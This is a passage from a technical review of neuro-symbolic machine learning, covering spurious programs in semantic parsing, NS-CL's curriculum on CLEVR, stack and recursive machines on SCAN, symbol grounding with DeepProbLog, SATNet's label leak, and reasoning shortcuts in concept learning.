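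The built-in operations are *sum*, *count*, *difference*, *greater*, *lesser*, *and*, *or*, *assign* and *reset*. *Assign* copies selected entries to the output, and *reset* selects all rows again. With 50,000 training examples, the system answered every question about one-column tables correctly and 99.1% of questions about ten-column tables. More than a third of the ten-column question templates did not appear in training, and the test tables were longer and had larger numbers. Recurrent networks reached at most about 80% on an easier version of the one-column task, and their accuracy fell to 30% when the numbers got larger.

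The network was hard to train even though these questions came from an artificial grammar. Neelakantan and colleagues had to add random noise to the gradients and retune two settings for each random start. The approach also requires operations whose results can be blended, and a blend can be right even when every result in it is wrong. For example, if the correct answer is 3, averaging the wrong answers 2 and 4 produces it.

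### Right answers from wrong programs

Guu and colleagues worked with SCONE, a dataset of instructions that change a small world, such as a row of people in colored hats and shirts. The training data give the state of the world after the instructions but no programs. In one example, a man in a yellow hat has to move to the left of a woman in blue. A program that moves the person in the red shirt to position 1 produces the same result, because the man is also wearing a red shirt and position 1 is the place to the left of the woman. A system that learns from this spurious program will associate the words "man in the yellow hat" with red shirts. On average, at least 1,600 programs gave the right result for each example, and almost all of them were spurious.

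Rewarding wrong programs that happen to give the right answer can badly distort training. Suppose a network samples the correct program with probability *p* = 0.001, and each wrong program gives the right answer with probability *s*. The share of rewarded programs that are correct is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

| What a program has to get right | Chance for a wrong program | Share of rewarded programs that are right |
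|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 1/2 | 0.2% |
| One question with 28 equally likely answers | 1/28 | 2.7% |
| The same yes-or-no question on 4 images | 1/16 | 1.6% |
| The same yes-or-no question on 10 images | 1/1,024 | 51% |

With a single yes-or-no question, 998 of every 1,000 rewards go to wrong programs. Asking the same question about ten independent images makes a reward much better evidence that the program is correct, but it also makes rewards much rarer.

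Goldman and colleagues worked with CNLVR, in which a system has to judge whether a sentence about colored shapes in boxes is true. Each sentence comes with four images, and they rewarded a program only if it was right on all four. Even so, their basic training method failed. They then wrote a lexicon of 25 entries that links words to parts of programs, for example "yellow" to a test for yellow. They used it to replace specific words with categories, so that "exactly 3 yellow squares" and "at least 2 blue circles" became the same pattern, and what the system learned from one phrase also applied to the other. They also wrote programs for 106 of these patterns. The resulting parser reached 82.5% accuracy, 14.7 percentage points better than the best earlier system, but its training relied on the lexicon and hand-written programs as well as the answers.

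The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because wrong programs don't fail independently on each image. A program that leaves out a usually redundant step may be right on nine images out of ten. More images help only if the wrong program and the correct one give different answers on some of them.

Training also tends to reinforce spurious programs. Guu and colleagues point out that both REINFORCE and beam search mostly explore programs to which the network already assigns high probability. There are many more spurious programs than correct ones, so the system usually finds a spurious one first, makes it more likely, and then finds it more often. Short programs start out more probable because they involve fewer choices. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the update even when the system has found both.

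Their remedy is to sometimes extend a random partial program during the search, instead of the most probable one, and to give more nearly equal weight in the update to all the programs that earned a reward. This improved on the best earlier results in all three parts of SCONE, by more than 30 percentage points in the hardest. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) found that REINFORCE-style methods can do better than maximum marginal likelihood if they sample programs from a different distribution than the one they are training. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) instead compares what the candidate programs return, takes a majority vote, and discards programs that are far from the majority. This can only work if the right programs agree with each other more than the spurious ones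 do.

### Learning concepts and programs together

In these language tasks, the system starts from an exact description of the world. With a photograph or a rendered image, it also has to learn what "red" and "cube" look like, and a wrong answer may come from the program or from the perception. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) trained both program generation and perception on CLEVR's questions and answers. Its system, NS-CL, divides the work in the same way as NS-VQA and also relies on hand-written operations, but it uses no annotated programs and no labels for color, shape, size or material.

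A detector first finds the objects in the image, and an image network turns each object into a list of numbers, its features. For each attribute, such as shape, a small trainable network called an attribute operator maps these features to a point in a separate space. Each concept, such as *cube*, is a trainable vector in that space. The probability that an object *o* is a cube depends on how closely the two point in the same direction:

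P(o is a cube) = σ( (cos(shape(o), cube) − γ) / τ )

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ and τ are constants. Relations such as *left* work similarly, but on the combined features of two objects.

The operations work on soft sets, which give each object a probability of belonging to the set. *Filter* takes the smaller of the probability that an object was in the set and the probability that it has the property. *Count* adds up the probabilities, and *exist* takes the largest. Consider again the four-object scene and the question "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" Suppose the system recognizes positions perfectly and gives each correct color or shape a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.1, except that it gives the red cube a 0.2 probability of being a sphere.

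| Step | Blue cube | Green sphere | Red sphere | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *filter red* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *filter sphere* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| *unique* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| *relate left* | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| *filter cube* | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The *unique* step turns the set into a choice of one object, so its probabilities add up to 1. *Count* returns 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 1.03, close to the right answer of 1. Every step is simple arithmetic, so training can trace an error in the count back to the vectors for *cube*, *sphere* and *red* and adjust them. Neural Programmer uses the same idea, but NS-CL applies it only to the objects. Its programs are still definite sequences of operations, which the question network learns to write through REINFORCE.

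If both networks started from nothing on the full set of questions, they would have the same circular problem as the 2017 module system. Mao and colleagues therefore used a curriculum with four stages:

1. **Single objects.** The system learns colors, shapes and other properties from short questions such as "What is the shape of the red object?", at first in scenes of three objects.
2. **Relations.** It learns concepts such as *left* from questions with one relation, while the concepts from the first stage stay fixed.
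3. **Complex questions.** The perception network stays fixed while the question network learns longer programs.
4. **Joint tuning.** All parts train together.

In the third stage the system runs every valid program for the question on the objects it has recognized, so it doesn't rely on luck to find one that gives the right answer. It keeps all the programs that do and trains on them as if they were annotations. Some of them are spurious, so it weights each program by its current probability. Spurious programs will fail on some scenes where the right one succeeds, so the right one should gradually become more probable. Guu and colleagues had found that such weights entrench spurious programs. They probably do less harm here because training on simpler questions has already made the right programs more probable than the spurious ones.

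Mao and colleagues needed the curriculum to train their model. When they didn't increase the number of objects gradually, the perception network stayed at chance level even on the simplest questions. When they didn't order the questions by complexity, joint training failed to converge.

NS-CL reached 98.9% on CLEVR without any annotated programs, the same as MAC. The difference between them appeared when there were fewer training images.

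| System | All training images | A tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC, with object outlines | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| Mascharka and colleagues | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| Mascharka and colleagues, with object outlines | 99.0% | 55.0% |

MAC's score here is lower than the one Hudson and Manning reported for a tenth of the questions, probably because a random tenth of the questions still covers most of the images. The rows with object outlines show that giving the other systems these outlines hardly helped them, so NS-CL's advantage does not seem to come mainly from its detector, which had learned to find objects from extra images. Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the hand-written operations, since the other systems have to learn from the data how to count.

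### The help that remained

The phrase "no annotated programs" leaves out a good deal of what people supplied.

| Help | Where NS-CL used it |
|---|---|
| List of operations, with hand-written code for each | everywhere |
| Object detector trained on 4,000 generated images with a box around every object | CLEVR |
| Image network trained on ImageNet | CLEVR (98.2% without it) |
| Hand-coded rules that pick out words such as "red", "left" and "shape" | reading CLEVR questions |
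| Curriculum ordered by number of objects and complexity of the question | training on CLEVR |
| An added question template | learning relations |
| Attribute operators trained beforehand and then frozen | CoGenT |
| Question network trained beforehand on the full dataset | larger scenes and deeper questions |

Some of this help depends on the programs. Mao and colleagues sorted questions into lessons by program depth, which they could do only because CLEVR's software generates each question from a program. The system benefited from this ordering, although it never received the programs themselves. They also noticed that every *relate* in CLEVR's questions is followed by a *filter*, which made relations hard to learn, so they added questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?", where the count depends directly on the relation.

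The help matters most for the claims about systematic generalization. NS-CL scored 98.8% on CoGenT's familiar pairings of color and shape and 98.9% on the reversed ones. But its attribute operators had been trained beforehand and stayed frozen, so only the concept vectors and the question network learned from the restricted images. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a system that learns its visual concepts directly from those images confuses shape with color, as earlier systems did. If the earlier training included cubes and cylinders in all colors, the operators that recognize shape and color had already been trained on the reversed pairings.

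Another test used training scenes with fewer than six objects and questions with programs less than five levels deep. On larger scenes with questions of any depth, NS-CL scored 98.8%, compared with 91.9% for the system of Mascharka and colleagues and 90.9% for the 2017 module system. This is good evidence that hand-written operations and well-separated concepts keep working in longer programs and larger scenes. It doesn't show that a system can work out longer programs than it has seen, because all three systems used question networks that had already trained on the full dataset, including the deeper questions.

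On photographs, Mao and colleagues took the programs from a ready-made grammar parser, as the first neural module networks had done, instead of learning them from answers. Their model was about as accurate as MAC and a simple baseline.

### Searching for derivations

SCAN makes it possible to test program search without the complication of images. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, built a system in which a network controls a small hand-written machine. The machine keeps a stack, a pile of partial results of which it works on the top one, and a separate memory. It has seven operations:

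- *Shift* reads the next word onto the top of the stack.
- *Reduce* replaces the top of the stack with a sequence of output symbols that the network chooses.
- *Push* and *pop* start and finish a partial result.
- Two *concatenate* operations join chosen items in a chosen order and put the result in memory or on the stack.
- *Final* returns the result.

For "jump twice", the network can read "jump", reduce it to JUMP, read "twice", and join item 0 (JUMP) to itself to get JUMP JUMP. For "thrice", it joins three copies. The network receives only the next word, the top two levels of the stack and the memory, so the rest of a long command can't interfere with its next step.

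The training data contain commands and actions but no traces of these operations. Chen and colleagues sorted the examples from short to long and had the system search for a trace that produces the right output for each one, guided by what it had learned from shorter examples. The network can always produce the right output by reading the whole command and then reducing it to the whole output in one step, but this spurious solution amounts to memorizing the example. The search therefore uses it only if it finds no other trace.

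The system also groups words into categories by comparing traces. If two commands lead to the same operations and differ only in what those operations act on, their words must play the same roles. This puts "jump" with "run" and "twice" with "thrice". The second pair makes the length split solvable, since the training commands include "around left twice" but not "around left thrice". The Stack Machine scored 100% on this split and on the "jump" split. In a different task, it learned to analyze the grammar of programs about 10 symbols long and made no errors on programs of 5,000 symbols.

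Chen and colleagues argue that their machine contains no knowledge specific to SCAN. That is true of each operation individually, but together the operations join and repeat sequences, which is almost exactly what SCAN requires. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same system got almost nothing right on PCFG, a set of string-editing commands, some of which take two strings as input. The stack operations couldn't represent these commands, and the search for traces struggled with the larger vocabulary and longer sequences. On SCAN, removing the part that learns word categories lowered accuracy to about 20% in three of five runs.

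Li and colleagues' Recursive Machine starts from more basic operations: zero, adding one, subtracting one, testing whether two things are equal, *if*, a few operations on lists, and a way for a program to call itself. It has to build a program for every word or symbol from these primitives. For multiplication, for example, it arrived at a rule that can be written as x × y = 0 if x is 0, and y + (x − 1) × y otherwise. A second component arranges the symbols in a tree, and when the input is an image, a third recognizes the symbols.

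Its training method, deduction-abduction, repairs wrong derivations instead of discarding them. Suppose the system reads a handwritten 2 + 3 × 9 as 2 + 3 × 5 and gets 17, while the right answer is 29. Deduction-abduction searches for a repair, starting at the top of the tree, whereas REINFORCE would use only the fact that 17 is wrong. For the sum to be 29 with 2 on the left, the right side must be 27, so 3 must be multiplied by 9. Relabeling the last digit as 9 repairs the derivation. The search can also change the shape of the tree or the meaning of a symbol, and it tries the more probable repairs first. The system then trains each component on the repaired derivation as if a person had annotated it.

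A repaired derivation can still be spurious. If the system reads 2 + 2 as 2 × 2, it gets 4 and has nothing to repair, so it can correct the mistake only by training on other sums.

| System | SCAN, longer outputs | PCFG, new combinations | PCFG, longer commands | Arithmetic, longer expressions with larger results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 13.8% | 53% | 30% | 24.3% |
| Best Transformer | 20.0% | 96% | 85% | 22.4% |
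| Stack Machine | 100% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Recursive Machine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |

The last column uses typed symbols. With handwritten symbols, the Recursive Machine scored 58.2% and the Transformer 19.0%. The remaining errors came partly from confusing opening and closing parentheses and partly from multiplication programs that called themselves too many times.

Li and colleagues prove that zero, adding one, the equality test and *if* are enough to reproduce any finite set of examples. Their proof uses a giant lookup table, which would be useless for new examples. The ability to generalize has to come from the rest of the design, in which each word has one program that applies wherever the word occurs and the tree determines how the programs combine. This strong assumption about how the task is organized holds exactly for SCAN, PCFG and arithmetic. Li and colleagues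 expect difficulties with real tasks, which involve many more concepts and in which one sentence may have several correct translations.

### Who supplies the operations and concepts now

Researchers have since adapted the Concept Learner to three-dimensional scenes, video, human motion and robots. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) review this work in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* and name reliance on a predefined DSL as a limitation of many such systems. A general programming language such as Python would add loops and recursion, but would make it much harder to trace errors back through a program. They also consider getting a system to design its own curriculum an unsolved problem.

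Some recent systems replace the fixed list of concepts with a large language model, which translates the question into a program and makes up names for the concepts it needs. The system then learns a new vector for each name. Using the language model also removes most of the program search. But the model has trained on huge amounts of text and code written by people, including many programs, so the system as a whole no longer learns its programs from answers alone.

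*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) keeps an explicit search, which it uses to find a rule that a set of example images follows. The method first prompts a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and then spends up to ten seconds searching for a program that expresses the rule. In one example, Qwen3-VL proposed a complicated rule when prompted directly and missed the simple rule about roundness that the search found. In tests with five models on five datasets, the method improved results on different kinds of images, including real photographs.

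Even with the right program, a system can learn the wrong concepts. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system, trained through a fixed program, that answered a CLEVR question correctly despite misjudging the size of an object. The program ignored that object, so the answer provided no training signal to correct the mistake.

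## Can a model learn its symbols when it is given only the rules?

NS-CL had to learn what "red" and "cube" look like while also learning to write programs. Researchers can study the first task by itself if they replace the learned programs with correct, hand-written rules that never change. A network then has to learn from the answers what the symbols in the rules refer to. Researchers call this symbol grounding.

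The usual test is MNIST addition, which uses small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each training example is two images and the sum of their digits, such as images of a 3 and a 5 with the number 8. The network never gets a label for an individual image.

### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language for tasks like this one, and *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) tested it more widely. The program for MNIST addition has two lines. One declares a neural network that reads an image and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The other is the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits.

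Many pairs of digits can have the same sum *s*, so the system adds up the probabilities of all of them:

P(sum = s) = Σ p(i | first image) · p(j | second image), summed over all i and j with i + j = s

Training adjusts the network to make the observed sums more probable. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, the images show a 0 and a 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 make 1, so:

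P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

The reading 0 + 1 accounts for 0.48 of this 0.50, or 96%. Knowing the sum therefore changes the probabilities a good deal.

| Reading | Before the sum is known | After |
|---|---|---|
| First image is a 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| First image is a 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| First image is another digit | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second image is a 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Second image is a 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
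| Second image is another digit | 0.20 | 0 |

Gradient descent raises or lowers the network's score for each digit in proportion to the difference between the two columns. The largest change is to the score for reading the second image as a 1. Each step closes only a small part of the difference, but over many examples the sums train the network as labels would.

Some sums are much more useful than others. If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, a sum of 9 fits ten pairs of digits equally well, and the network learns nothing from it. A sum of 0 or 18 fits only one pair, so it labels both images. Once the network recognizes zeros and nines, the sum of any pair that includes one of them determines the other digit.

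Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a generic network that chose directly among the possible sums.

| Task | Training examples | DeepProbLog | Generic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 95.2% | 60.9% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 87.2% | 1.3% |
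| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 72.7% | 0.8% |

The rule helps most when there are few examples, although the result with 300 examples varied widely between runs. The digit network trained on the one-digit task also scored 93.4% on two-digit numbers without further training. This is systematic generalization, but it came from the program, which people changed to handle longer numbers.

### The cost of considering every explanation

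Up to 10^N pairs of *N*-digit numbers can have the same sum, which is ten pairs for one-digit numbers and a million billion for 15-digit numbers. DeepProbLog's exact calculation has to include every such pair. It saves time by turning the sum of probabilities into a circuit that shares repeated steps, and it reuses the circuit for every example with the same answer. Preparing an example took about 0.01 seconds for one-digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game. But Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that exact calculation remains intractable in the worst case.

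Addition has a structure that avoids the explosion in combinations. *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds column by column, as people do on paper, and passes only the probability of a carry to the next column. Each column involves at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of digits. However, a person has to notice this structure and write it into the program. Longer numbers also leave fewer training examples. If each of MNIST's 60,000 training images appears only once, they make 30,000 one-digit sums but only 2,000 sums of 15-digit numbers.

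*Scallop* saves time by approximating the answer's probability from only the *k* most probable proofs, which are ways of deriving the answer from the rules. With *k* = 1, it would keep 0 + 1 in the example above and calculate 0.48 instead of 0.50. The error is small because the network's digit predictions are already fairly confident. Early in training, the ten pairs that make 9 are about equally probable, so keeping only one is a guess. A larger *k* is less likely to drop the right pair but takes longer to run.

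Abductive learning always chooses one explanation. As *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes it, if the network's readings don't give the right answer, the system lists all the readings that would and picks the one closest to the network's prediction. It then trains the network on this choice as if it were correct, much as the Recursive Machine does with its repaired derivations. Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5, the network reads 3 and 5, and the sum is 9. Both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 change only one reading. If the system picks 3 + 6, it trains the network on two wrong labels, and later rounds may reinforce the mistake.

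Abductive learning has the advantage of needing only rules that can check an answer, whereas DeepProbLog and Scallop also need to calculate how a small change in each probability would affect the result. Marconato and colleagues add in their overview that abductive learning can take less computation because it doesn't sum over all the readings, but that it gets stuck in poor solutions more easily. The list of candidates can also grow as fast as DeepProbLog's sum. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), an early version, relied on a trial-and-error search that the paper calls naive.

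### SATNet and the leaked labels

SATNet is designed to learn the rules as well as the symbols. It is a network layer that works like a solver for MAXSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The layer learns these constraints during training. It seemed to learn Sudoku from puzzles with handwritten digits, without being given the digits' identities or the rules.

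*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that SATNet's published code leaked digit labels during training. The leak is easy to miss because a solved Sudoku also contains the starting digits. Without the leaked labels, SATNet's accuracy on the visual puzzles was 0%. The leak doesn't affect its success on Sudoku with typed symbols, so it could learn the rules but not what the images meant. Even matching individual digit images to symbols worked only with the right settings.

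Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, got visual Sudoku to work without the leak. They first trained the image network with self-supervision, where the training signal comes from the data instead of human labels. Adding a proofreading step improved the results. Their work showed that a model can learn symbols and rules together, which the original experiment hadn't shown.

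### When the wrong symbols fit the rules

SATNet's failure was obvious once the labels were removed, but a system can also learn the wrong symbols and still answer every question correctly. This happens through a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still satisfies the given rules on all training data. Unlike in a spurious program, the operations are right and only the meanings are wrong.

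The smallest case has two digits, 0 and 1, and a single training example, 0 + 1 = 1. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 calculates 1 + 0 = 1, which is also correct. Adding the example 0 + 0 = 0 rules out this swap, because the swapped network would calculate 1 + 1 = 2.

More examples don't help if the rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

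| Digits in the images | Sum, right and swapped | XOR, right and swapped | "And", right and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The swapped network makes no mistakes on XOR, so its accuracy can't reveal the problem. But when someone reuses the digits for "and", which returns 1 only if both digits are 1, the network gets both pairs of equal digits wrong.

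Manhaeve and colleagues had run into this problem with pictures of two coins, labeled only "same" or "different". In 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one, and 33 found another that fit equally well, for example with heads and tails reversed. When ten examples also had a heads-or-tails label for one coin, 92% of runs found the intended solution.

Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, when the same network reads each image separately, a simple test shows whether learning the right answers also leads to the right symbols. The test is to put the same symbol in every slot of the rule and compare the answers. If two different symbols give the same answer, as 0 and 1 do in XOR, a system can get every answer right and every symbol wrong. If all the answers differ, as they do for 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9, a system that learns the right answers also learns the right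 symbols. This guarantee only helps if the training data cover enough of the possible pairs.

### How common shortcuts are

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let α be a possible reading, which maps the true symbols **g** to the network's symbols α(**g**), and let β be the rule. The reading fits the training data if β(α(**g**)) = β(**g**) for every **g** that occurs in training. The number of shortcuts is the number of such readings minus one, since one of them is correct.

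For XOR with three bits, each answer fits four of the eight possible combinations of bits. A network that reads all three bits together can read each combination as any of the four with the same answer and still get the answer right, so 4⁸ ways of reading the eight combinations fit the rule.

| Added constraint | Readings that fit every answer |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
| Labels for one combination with each answer | 4,096 |
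| Different combinations must get different readings | 576 |
| The same network reads each bit separately | 1 |

The last constraint works because swapping 0 and 1 would turn 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1, which has a different answer. With two bits, the swap never changes the answer, so separate reading doesn't prevent it in the smaller XOR task.

Marconato and colleagues tested whether systems actually learn these shortcuts, using DeepProbLog and two other methods. Semantic Loss penalizes a network when its symbols and answers break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks turn the rules into arithmetic on degrees of truth. They kept 30 well-trained runs of each method. When the network read all its inputs together, every run on three-bit XOR learned a shortcut, as did 83% to 100% of runs on MNIST addition, even though training included every combination of bits or digits. When the network read the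 inputs separately, no run learned a shortcut. DeepProbLog's original success on MNIST addition therefore owed a lot to its program sending each image to the same digit network, a design choice that is easy to miss.

Reading each digit separately was not enough for a model to learn the correct digits when the training data left out most pairs. In MNIST-EvenOdd, training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits and never pairs an even digit with an odd one. The sums for the even digits are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A model can misread every even digit and still get all four sums right if it reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7.

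Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies. The first labels only the digits 4 and 9. The second, reconstruction, trains another network to redraw the images from the symbols, which discourages using one symbol for different digits. The third, an entropy penalty, encourages the network to use all the symbols about equally often. The table gives F1 scores for recognizing digits, where 100 is perfect.

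| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums while recognizing almost no digits. In principle, the labels for 4 and 9 should have been enough to determine the other digits. Knowing 4 determines 6 through 4 + 6 = 10, 6 then determines 0 through 0 + 6 = 6, and so on. But DeepProbLog misread even the labeled digits, and Logic Tensor Networks converged to a solution that used only three digits. Counting shortcuts shows which solutions fit perfectly, but training can get stuck before reaching any of them.

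Training on a second task worked much better. On another dataset, which contained only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, all three systems had an F1 score of 0 for digits when trained on sums alone. The scores were 38 to 78 with products alone and 98 to 100 with both. Each task rules out shortcuts that the other allows. For example, reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gives the right sums, but it makes the product of 0 and 2 equal 1 instead of 0. This remedy needs a second answer for each example but no digit labels.

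### What the remedies cost on real images

BDD-OIA is a dataset of photographs taken from moving cars. A system uses 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red light" and "person", to decide whether the car can move forward, stop or turn. If the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a system that confuses the two still stops correctly. But if the same concepts are reused in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights, the ambulance could drive on with people in the road.

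Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and only 39.4 on the concepts. An entropy penalty raised the concept score to 48.1. Concept labels raised it to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. BDD-OIA labels all 21 concepts in about 16,000 training images, which makes roughly 336,000 labels, while ten were enough for the coins. Some of the BDD-OIA labels were wrong, especially for left turns, so even this many labels didn't guarantee that the model learned the right concepts.

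Whether that expense is worthwhile depends on what the system is for. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that shortcuts matter when people want to reuse the symbols or rely on them as explanations, but not when they only want correct answers that obey the rules. Reuse and explanation are much of the reason people build such systems.

Renaming the symbols after training takes less work and would fix the swap in XOR, but it can't separate digits that a network has merged into one symbol. Reconstruction discourages merging but allows swaps. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the network would have to redraw each pedestrian separately from the background. Extra tasks help only if they are well chosen. For example, a system trained on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and also trained to predict whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second, can still map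 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 4, 3 and 6.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that uses only a few labels. It averages the labeled examples of each concept to form a prototype, and the network assigns a new image to a concept according to how close it is to the prototypes. This greatly reduces the number of possible shortcuts if examples of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. According to the 2025 overview, both prototypes and full concept labels prevent shortcuts on tests with digits, simple shapes and CLEVR scenes, but neither does so on BDD-OIA. Large pretrained models could supply the labels instead of people, but they still make mistakes on basic concepts. The overview concludes that researchers have not yet found an effective remedy that doesn't require extensive labeling.

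### Finding out which symbols are ambiguous

People can check for shortcuts before they train anything. The 2024 benchmark collection rsbench includes arithmetic, logic and driving tasks, and a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and gives a procedure for checking whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. In one of its examples, a network can swap 1 and 2 in a set of addition problems without breaking any constraint. But a task that allows no such swaps can still have other shortcuts.

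If some shortcuts remain, the system should at least be uncertain about the symbols they affect. Most systems aren't, partly because they predict each symbol independently. Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and their XOR is known to be 1. The readings 0, 1 and 1, 0 fit equally well, so each should get a probability of 0.5. But if the system separately gives each image a 0.5 probability of being a 1, all four possible readings get 0.25, and half of the probability goes to readings with the wrong XOR. Training therefore favors confidently choosing one of the two readings that fit.

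A method called bears (2024) trains several networks and encourages them to find different solutions. In the driving task, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, while both recognize green lights. Their averaged predictions are uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. Five to ten networks are usually enough. NeSyDM (2026) needs only one network, which fills in the symbols over several steps so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. It recognizes concepts in unfamiliar data at least as well as bears, and its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well.

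Neither method removes the shortcuts, but both show people which labels would be most useful. In tests of the BEARS method, labeling the concepts with the highest uncertainty under BEARS corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by the uncertainty of DeepProbLog-style systems, which is often uninformative.

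## Do learned operations still work when they are combined in new ways?

A module network has to learn its operations as well as its symbols, so a module labeled *filter red* may work in every training program and still fail when a new program connects it to different modules. CLEVR's ordinary test can't detect this, because its questions use the same kinds of programs as the training questions. The test also doesn't separate module networks from FiLM and MAC, which score about as well without modules for particular operations. Two later tests, SQOOP and CLOSURE, compare both kinds of network on new combinations.

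### How FiLM and MAC use the question

FiLM, the design by Perez and colleagues, lets the question adjust an image network. The image network produces feature maps, which are grids that show how strongly a feature, such as a color or an edge, appears at each place in the image. A recurrent network reads the question and computes two numbers, γ and β, for each map. FiLM then changes every value F in that map in the same way:

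new F = γF + β

The next step replaces negative values with 0. Suppose a map has the value 0.9 at red objects and 0.2 everywhere else. With γ = 2 and β = −1, these values become 0.8 and −0.6, so only the red objects remain. With γ = 0 and β = 0, the whole map becomes 0. The model has four blocks of 128 maps, so the question affects the image network through only 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers. None of these numbers is specific to a location, but strengthening a feature highlights the places where it occurs. When FiLM answered correctly, the features that decided the answer came mostly from areas near the relevant objects.

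MAC answers a question in a fixed number of steps, 12 by default. It keeps a control state, which represents the current operation, and a separate memory, which holds the result so far. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* divides each step into three parts:

1. **Control.** The network gives every word in the question a weight and averages the words using these weights.
2. **Read.** It weights the regions of the image by how well they fit the control state and the memory, and averages the regions.
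3. **Write.** It combines this average with the memory to form a new result.

In one example, the first step attends to a tiny blue block, the second to the sphere in front of it, and the third to the purple cylinder that the question is about. When the control state used the whole question instead of attending to a few words at a time, accuracy on CLEVR fell by 18.5%.

Neither FiLM nor MAC has a separate part for "red" or "left of". FiLM turns the whole question into one list of numbers before using it to process the image, so a word isn't guaranteed to have the same effect in every question. MAC can handle words separately, but it has to learn to do so.

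### New pairs of known objects

A system that knows every object and relation should be able to answer questions about any two objects, and Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) built SQOOP to test this in *Systematic Generalization*. SQOOP has 36 objects (the letters and the ten digits) and four relations: left of, right of, above and below. These combine into 5,040 questions (36 × 35 × 4) of the form "Is A left of B?" Each image contains five objects. When the answer is no, A is still to the left of something else, and something else is to the left of B, so a system can't find the answer by checking only one of the two objects.

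In training, each left-hand object appears with only *k* different right-hand objects. At *k* = 1, for example, questions that start with A might always end with B. This gives 144 different training questions and leaves the other 4,896 for the test. Every training set has a million examples, so a smaller *k* reduces the variety of the data but not the amount.

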